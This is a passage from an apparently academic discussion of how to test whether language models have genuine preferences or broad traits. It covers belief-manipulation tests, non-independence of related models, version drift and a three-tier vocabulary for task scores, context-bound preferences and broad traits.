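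Because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, researchers can test for a preference by changing what the model believes, but most studies don't. Suppose a model always stops at 33 boxes in the bomb task. The researcher then tells it that the computer collects the boxes in order and that the bomb is in one of the last ten of the 100 boxes. Anyone who wants more money can now safely take 90. If the model understands this and still stops at 33, it has a habit specific to bomb tasks rather than a preference about risk, however consistently it makes that choice.

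Interpretivists hold that an agent has a preference if attributing it is the best way to make sense of what the agent does. For them, it is enough that the attribution accurately predicts behavior across many situations. Functionalists also require a state that works with beliefs to produce choices. The two groups would mostly ask for the same experiments, because a superficial rule such as choosing the longer description fails both standards once the descriptions change.

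Behavioral and internal tests for a trait could disagree about a model whose answers agree across many tasks but come from separate habits. Looking inside the model could help predict the effects of further training. If one cause produces the agreement, training that makes the model bolder in one task should make it bolder in the others, whereas if several habits produce it, training could change one and leave the rest alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act in examining whether language models have beliefs and desires. Successful prediction across varied tasks seems sufficient to call a preference a trait, but more is required to say that the model wants something or that frustrating its preference would be bad for it.

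### Problems peculiar to language models

Related models are not independent subjects. Suppose six companies each contribute five models, and scores within a company have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average, the 30 models provide as much information as ten unrelated ones, since 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Contreras collected 30 runs from each of 25 models and counted each model, rather than each run, as a subject. With 25 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Wrongly counting all 750 runs as subjects would lower that threshold to about 0.07.

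Contreras removed each of the 17 developers' models in turn to test how much the results depended on any one company. The five groups of questions mostly held together, except verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Verbosity was also the only group in which self-descriptions came close to predicting behaviour.

Unlike a person, a released model doesn't change over time. Its weights are fixed, so asking it again a year later only repeats the test. Change comes with new versions, and a score can miss it. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores that Fish and colleagues published for OpenAI's main models in the large lotteries stayed between −0.35 and −0.39. Over the same versions, the models' scores for written advice fell from −0.06 to −0.74, a drop of nearly twice the standard deviation among all 29 models. The advice had become much more cautious, which the lottery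 scores alone would not have shown.

Developers can also train a preference into a model, as Buchanan and Foster did with attitudes to risk. Such a preference can still count as a trait if it extends beyond the training questions, since people also get some of their traits from upbringing. Familiar questionnaires are weak evidence that it does, because models may have seen them in training. Fish and colleagues consider this almost certain for the DOSPERT risk questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of themselves in questionnaires became more stable after the models learned to follow instructions, but Contreras's results show that such stability need not extend to behaviour.

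More capable models tend to give less noisy answers, but they may respond more to context. In a hypothetical example, the lasting differences between models have a variance of 0.04 in both a less capable group and a more capable one. The interaction variance is 0.04 in the less capable group and 0.08 in the more capable group, while the noise variance is 0.06 and 0.01. With one answer to one task, the coefficients are 0.29 for the less capable group and 0.31 for the more capable group. With ten answers, they are 0.47 and 0.33, so rankings on one task predict rankings on others less well for the more capable models, even though those models repeat their answers more consistently. Greater consistency in more capable models is therefore not enough to show that broad traits are emerging.

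### Three levels of claim

Much of the disagreement about models' preferences would disappear if researchers used different words for results that need different amounts of evidence.

| Term | What it claims | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | This version of the model answers this task in this way | Repeated answers with the options in different orders, and a report of the prompt, settings and noise |
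| Context-bound preference | The model orders options in this way within a stated kind of situation | Stability under irrelevant changes, agreement between tasks with different formats, sensible responses to new information, evidence that skill doesn't explain the choices, and correct predictions of new choices in that situation |
| Broad trait | The model differs from others in a lasting way across many kinds of situation | All of the above across unlike tasks and contexts, distinctness from other traits, and predictions of behaviour in separate conversations that hold for several companies and for models released later |

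*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* uses the common thresholds for the coefficient, 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals. These thresholds are conventions, and a claim should rest on the whole confidence interval. The choice of tasks matters more than the threshold, because eight lottery lists could easily reach 0.80 and still support only a claim about lottery lists.

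A pattern such as "bold with activities, cautious with large sums" can count as a trait if it recurs in new tasks of both kinds and distinguishes one model from others. The trait's name should then say where the model is bold and where it is cautious. A model that fails the tests for a broad trait may still have several context-bound preferences, and a firm that uses it in only one of those contexts may need to know only its preference there.
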